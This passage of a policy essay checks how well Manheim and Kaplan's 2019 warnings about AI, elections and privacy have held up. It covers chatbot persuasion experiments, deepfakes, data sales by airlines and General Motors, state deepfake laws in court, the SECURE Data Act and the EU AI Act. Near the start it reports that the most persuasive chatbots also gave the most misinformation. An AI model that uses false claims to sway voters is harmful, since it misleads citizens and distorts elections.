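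Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and also the most misinformation. Vargiu and Nai add that the chatbots' claims were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Manheim and Kaplan had worried about hidden messages that exploit a person's emotions, but these chatbots persuaded people openly, with many claims, some of them false. This is closer to their passage on synthetic text than to their section on psychographics.

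An effect of this size in an experiment may still be invisible at the polls, for several reasons:

- **Attention.** Researchers paid people to have the conversation. A campaign has to find voters who are willing to argue with its chatbot, and these may be the voters who already agree. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 study which concluded that traditional campaign methods are still much easier to scale.
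- **The scale.** A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale still votes for the same candidate. Only people near the middle are likely to switch.
- **Time.** If two-thirds of the effect disappears within a month or so, a conversation in September may matter little in November.
- **Competition.** In the experiments, each person heard from one side. In a campaign, both sides can use chatbots, and their effects may partly cancel out.

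Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The effects could also be larger there, because a chatbot that hid its purpose might meet less resistance.

The attention problem is probably the most important of these, and it may shrink as people turn to AI for everyday questions. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey of several countries in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information. If that share rises a lot, the company that runs a popular chatbot could reach voters without buying their attention. Simon and Altay think this is unlikely because they expect the public to notice and regulators to step in, but they don't rule it out. The scenario resembles the warning Manheim and Kaplan took from Jonathan Zittrain, that a platform could tilt an election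 by choosing what its users see.

### Trust, true news and the Democracy Index

Manheim and Kaplan feared for more than elections. Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* that attention should now shift from the 2024 elections to slower damage. They predict that AI will replace some of the communication between citizens and their representatives, concentrate wealth and power until only the appearance of democracy remains, and further weaken trustworthy sources of information.

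They acknowledge that people misused AI in 2024. *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), the Spanish translation of their essay, lists chatbots that imitated politicians, fake newspapers full of AI text, and non-consensual sexual images of female candidates. Such images can drive women out of politics without changing anyone's vote, so a study of election results would miss the harm. The three longer-term risks are forecasts, and so far they have less evidence behind them than the findings about 2024. The third repeats Manheim and Kaplan's concern about the decline of the press.

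In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. If so, the greater danger from deepfakes may be that people stop believing real recordings.

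The liar's dividend would grow under that condition. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested it in survey experiments by showing Americans reports of real political scandals, followed by the politician's claim that the story was false. The denial won back some support when the report was in writing but had little effect when there was video. Simon and Altay call this limited evidence and doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying. The video result may not last, since it depends on people continuing to trust video.

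Manheim and Kaplan's claim that "the advantage goes to fake news" has held up less well. They argued that fact-checking can backfire by repeating the falsehood. Simon and Altay report that fact-checking reliably reduces false beliefs, although it hardly changes how people feel about a candidate.

Gartner's forecast that by 2022 most people would read more false information than true was almost certainly wrong. Nobody has a full count of what each person reads, but research on exposure is strong evidence against it. A review that Simon and Altay quote found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low and concentrated in "a narrow fringe" of people who look for it.

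The United States' score in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index has fallen, as Manheim and Kaplan feared, but only slightly, from 7.98 out of 10 for 2017 to 7.85 for 2024. In their abstract, they noted the country's demotion to a "flawed democracy" in the index and blamed Russian interference and Cambridge Analytica for much of the public disaffection behind it. The demotion actually came in the edition for 2016, and the Economist Intelligence Unit traced it to a decades-long loss of confidence in government. The score combines 60 indicators, from voter turnout to civil liberties, and none of them isolates the effect of AI.

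## Were its warnings about privacy and weak regulation borne out?

Manheim and Kaplan's warnings about privacy have held up better than their warnings about elections. In recent cases, companies and government agencies have combined personal data much as the article described. Chatbots have also become a source of data, which Manheim and Kaplan did not anticipate. Congress has not enacted the article's main recommendations. States and the European Union have adopted parts of several of them, but federal courts have blocked some of the state laws.

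### Combined data since 2019

The Airlines Reporting Corporation, a clearinghouse owned by major American airlines, sold US Customs and Border Protection records of domestic flights, including passengers' names, itineraries and payment details. In 2025, the news site 404 Media published the contract documents, including a clause in which the company asked the agency not to name it as the source. Later that year, the company said it would end the program.

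Manheim and Kaplan listed travel companies among the third parties whose records the government could get without a warrant (page 126). But their account of the third-party doctrine was already incomplete, because their pages on government surveillance don't mention *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location history. Agencies have treated purchases as outside that ruling, on the grounds that the seller isn't compelled to hand over the data. The House passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

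A case against General Motors shows how companies combine data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in January 2025 that the company had recorded some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with hard braking and late-night driving, and had sold the data without proper consent. Consumer reporting agencies used the data in reports that insurers relied on to set prices or refuse coverage. General Motors settled, and the FTC barred it from giving such data to those agencies for five years. The case fits the article's account of informational privacy, but it offers little evidence about decisional privacy because nobody used the data to steer drivers' choices.

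The federal government has also begun to merge records it already holds. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. On 3 December 2026 Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act in response to the administration's handling of personal data. Her announcement, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), accuses the administration of "blatant disregard" for privacy. Manheim and Kaplan gave government surveillance less than two pages, so they probably underestimated this part of the problem.

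Cisco's forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 was far too high. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 22 billion that year, including phones and computers. Cisco also expected a trillion by 2022, when the firm counted about 14 billion, excluding phones and computers. These errors do little to weaken the argument about privacy, since General Motors needed only one device per driver to collect data.

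### What generative AI added

Manheim and Kaplan assumed that companies collect personal data to profile people. Developers of generative AI also collect it to train their models, by copying large parts of the public web, including what people have written there about themselves and others. Many of those people have never used the developer's product, so they did not even get a free service in exchange.

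In May 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult users in the European Union unless they objected. A German consumer group asked a Cologne court to stop it, but the court refused, accepting that Meta had a "legitimate interest" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Manheim and Kaplan had summed up European law as an opt-in system (page 169), but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. Copying the GDPR would therefore not have given Americans the opt-in rule that Manheim and Kaplan wanted.

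People also confide in chatbots. In summer 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health and relationships, appeared in Google results because users had made shared links searchable, perhaps without understanding the setting. OpenAI removed the option. That October, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising.

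Cambridge Analytica had to guess at people's personalities from a quiz and their Facebook activity, whereas a chatbot company can read what its users want and worry about in their own words. This makes the article's concern about decisional privacy more plausible, though in the experiments on political persuasion, personalizing messages did little to make them more persuasive.

### The federal privacy bill

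Bipartisan privacy bills failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024. The current proposal, the SECURE Data Act, comes from House Republicans and had a subcommittee hearing in June 2026. It had not become law by early December. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the bill with Manheim and Kaplan's wish list:

| Subject | Wish list of 2019 | SECURE Data Act |
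| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Opt-in | Opt-out in general, opt-in for sensitive data |
| Later uses of data | Full transparency | Notice of purposes and of the types of data shared |
| Automated decisions | Human supervision and a stated justification | Right to opt out of profiling for decisions with a legal effect |
| Enforcement | Penalties and private lawsuits | FTC and state attorneys general, no private lawsuits |
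| State privacy laws | Not addressed | Overrides those on the same subjects |

The bill would limit companies to the data they need for purposes they have disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that this rule would let companies collect whatever they like if they mention it in a policy that few people read. Manheim and Kaplan had made a similar point with an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person typically encounters would take 76 eight-hour days (page 164).

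Opt-in consent has a related weakness. Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said at the hearing that he often scrolls past the policies he is asked to accept and clicks "yes." If most people do the same, an opt-in rule would protect them less than Manheim and Kaplan hoped, and direct limits on what companies may collect would matter more.

The main dispute is whether the bill should override state privacy laws, which 22 states now have. Republicans say businesses need one national rule. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' right to have all data brokers delete their data with a single request.

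Manheim and Kaplan noted in 2019 that technology companies had started lobbying for a federal law to override California's (pages 162 and 163), and they warned that federal rules on AI could turn out "anemic and industry oriented" (page 183). But they did not say whether a weak national law would be better than strong laws in some states, which is the choice Congress now faces.

Legislation on children's privacy has advanced further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported a June agreement that included provisions on privacy and data brokers. The House then passed the bill, but according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*, key senators oppose it because they think it does too little to hold large technology companies accountable.

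### Explanations, training data and market power

No general federal law gives Americans a right to human review or an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them. California comes closest to providing these rights. Its privacy regulator completed rules in 2025 that require businesses using automated systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to notify people, explain the decision on request and usually offer a way to opt out. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

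Federal policy on bias has moved away from the article's proposal to drop the requirement to prove intent. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the existing civil rights rules that have no such requirement.

New laws on training data require less than the inspection Manheim and Kaplan wanted. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and say whether the data includes personal information. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary. A summary may tell people what kinds of sources a developer used, but it doesn't let them check the data for errors or bias.

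American antitrust enforcement has revived since Manheim and Kaplan described it as in "a deep freeze" (page 172), but the results have been limited. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He ordered it to share some search data with rivals and restricted its exclusive contracts, including those for its AI products. Two months later another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

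### Platform immunity and election deepfakes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Congress has not acted on Manheim and Kaplan's proposal to curb disinformation by narrowing this immunity.

California tried to regulate the platforms itself with AB 2655, which would have made them remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). In August 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) permanently blocked the law because it conflicts with Section 230. Manheim and Kaplan, whose aim was much the same as the law's, had wanted to narrow the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms.

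California has appealed. The parties filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by a legal group on the challengers' side. In its brief for the video platform Rumble, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) argues that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment by discriminating against certain viewpoints and compelling speech. The lead challenger, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, which shows how easily a ban on deception can reach satire. The same court struck down AB 2839, a companion law aimed at people who distribute deceptive election content, on First Amendment grounds.

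In a narrower ruling in September 2026, a federal judge barred Montana officials from enforcing the state's law on AI campaign advertisements against a former Republican legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Lutey describes the law as a ban on using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position, while MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it as requiring disclaimers on negative advertisements. If a disclaimer is enough to comply, the ruling is a bad sign for disclosure rules, which are milder than bans and closer to what Manheim and Kaplan proposed. Painter's plan for public warnings might fare better, because the government would be speaking for itself rather than forcing a campaign to speak.

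Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes remains in force after two procedural rulings that did not settle whether it is constitutional. A federal judge found that X Corp. had not shown the kind of harm needed to sue, as Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the ban for a state legislator who had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

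States have had more success regulating fake sexual images. Minnesota can fine companies whose tools create fake nude images of real people while a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said such a law is probably much easier to defend than California's, which restricted political speech.

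### Do privacy rules burden speech and innovation?

Technology companies also use the First Amendment to challenge privacy laws. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 restricts how websites use children's data and requires them to estimate users' ages. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls it a "Speech Code" that would keep people from lawful content. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the group had not justified blocking the whole act, according to the law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

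Both sides presented the decision as a win. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) emphasizes the court's criticism that NetChoice brings sweeping challenges without the necessary legal analysis and evidence. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked. If that is right, most of the act's limits on using children's data are not in force.

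The better reply to the speech objection is to distinguish rules about data from rules about content. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the defeat of content rules in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, a statement on an earlier ruling in the dispute, but argued that stronger privacy laws can satisfy the First Amendment. Most of Manheim and Kaplan's privacy list concerns what companies do with data, so it has a better chance in court than their proposal on disinformation. Data rules can fail too, as the design code shows.

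There is also evidence for the objection that privacy regulation harms innovation. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. They did not put a value on the privacy that users gained, so the study shows that the law did some harm but not that it was a mistake. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House committee, argues that the United States is competing with China rather than Europe, and that business groups complain about the cost of following many state laws. A single national law would address that complaint whether it was strict or lenient.

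### Do Europe's rules bind American companies?

Manheim and Kaplan predicted that European AI rules, if enacted, could bind American companies as the GDPR had (page 179). They were right on the legal point, since the AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply, but Meta had refused to sign it.

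The act differs from the European Parliament's 2017 proposals, which Manheim and Kaplan discussed. It requires human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems, but in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. That November, the Commission also proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Manheim and Kaplan were less accurate in suggesting that European law fills "the void in U.S. privacy law" (page 179). Companies can offer different versions of a product in different places. Meta excluded the EU when it began using chatbot conversations to choose advertisements, so Americans did not get the protection that Europeans kept. Companies can also withdraw a service, as Google and Meta did when they stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before strict rules on targeting such advertisements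 took effect in October 2025.

### Congress and the "major event"

Manheim and Kaplan thought Congress might not adopt their recommendations without "a major event or systemic reconfiguration" (page 185). More than seven years later, Congress has still not passed a general law on privacy or AI. This was an easy forecast, since by their account the last major federal privacy law dated from 1986 (page 186). They also hedged it, adding that "we may be in for a surprise."

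Congress has passed narrower laws without waiting for a crisis. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House approved it 409 to 2.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a great deal of legislative activity. Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Much of the fight has been over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

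More recent drafts would limit state AI laws but offer federal rules in exchange. One from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft from September would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

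If either draft becomes law, Congress will have addressed dangerous models first, a subject Manheim and Kaplan largely set aside. It may still have postponed action on consumer privacy and election disinformation.
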